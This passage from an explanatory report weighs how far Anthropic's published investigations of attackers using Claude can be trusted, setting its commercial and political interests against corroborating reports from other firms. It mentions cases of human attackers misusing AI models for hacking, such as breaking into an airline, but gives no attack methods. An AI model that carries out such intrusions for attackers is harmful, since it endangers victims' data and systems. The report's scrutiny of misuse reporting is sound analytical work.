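The indicators probably contributed to the warmer reception, but by September 2026 Amazon, Gambit Security and Microsoft had also published investigations of attackers who used AI, so the general idea no longer depended on one company's word. Experts could also praise Anthropic for publishing so much without accepting that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

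### Do Anthropic's interests make the report less credible?

DeepLearning.AI argued that AI companies sometimes promote the power of their products by emphasising the harm those products can cause. People who hear that a model can do the work of a team of hackers may conclude that it can also do the work of a team of programmers. DeepLearning.AI has interests of its own, because it teaches people to build AI products.

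Its article also mentions that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people into supporting rules that would benefit it. Sacks said this a month before the report on GTG-1002 was published, so he was not judging its evidence.

The Associated Press mentioned that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November, ten weeks after the report. The plan gave Anthropic a reason to look responsible. But investors might also worry about a product that criminals had used to break into an airline and steal payment records, and victims' lawyers might find the report useful. The timing alone does not show which way Anthropic would have wanted to slant its findings.

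Anthropic benefits from reporting that it found no malicious hacking with its newest and most powerful models, and from accusing Chinese competitors of copying Claude. It has less to gain from admitting that a hacktivist used stolen keys to access its models for a month, or that people still made the important decisions in attacks it describes as highly automated, so those admissions deserve somewhat more trust. Its interest in the claim about sophisticated attackers is mixed, because the claim advertises Claude's abilities but also gives governments a reason to restrict them.

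Anthropic's defenders can reply that nobody else can report this activity. That is largely true of the instructions attackers give to Claude, although conversations with an AI sometimes become public, as they did in the Mexican case. Other companies can sometimes report the attacks themselves, as ReliaQuest and then Microsoft did when they described the Russian hotel Wi-Fi campaign before Anthropic.

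Mishcon de Reya cautioned that the data in the June 2026 study of banned accounts probably understates what the most capable attackers do, because they may deliberately avoid Claude. So even if commercial interest leads Anthropic to exaggerate AI's role in the cases it publishes, the overall problem could still be larger than Anthropic can see.

Anthropic's report is worth reading because the company holds records nobody else has, but this also makes any errors harder for others to catch. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting a few independent investigators examine the logs of selected cases. It could not simply publish the logs, because they contain stolen personal data and working attack methods. But reviewers bound to secrecy could check who found the hacktivist's WordPress flaw, or whether the students in GTG-10007 asked Claude questions like those of a beginner or those of an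 expert in a hurry.
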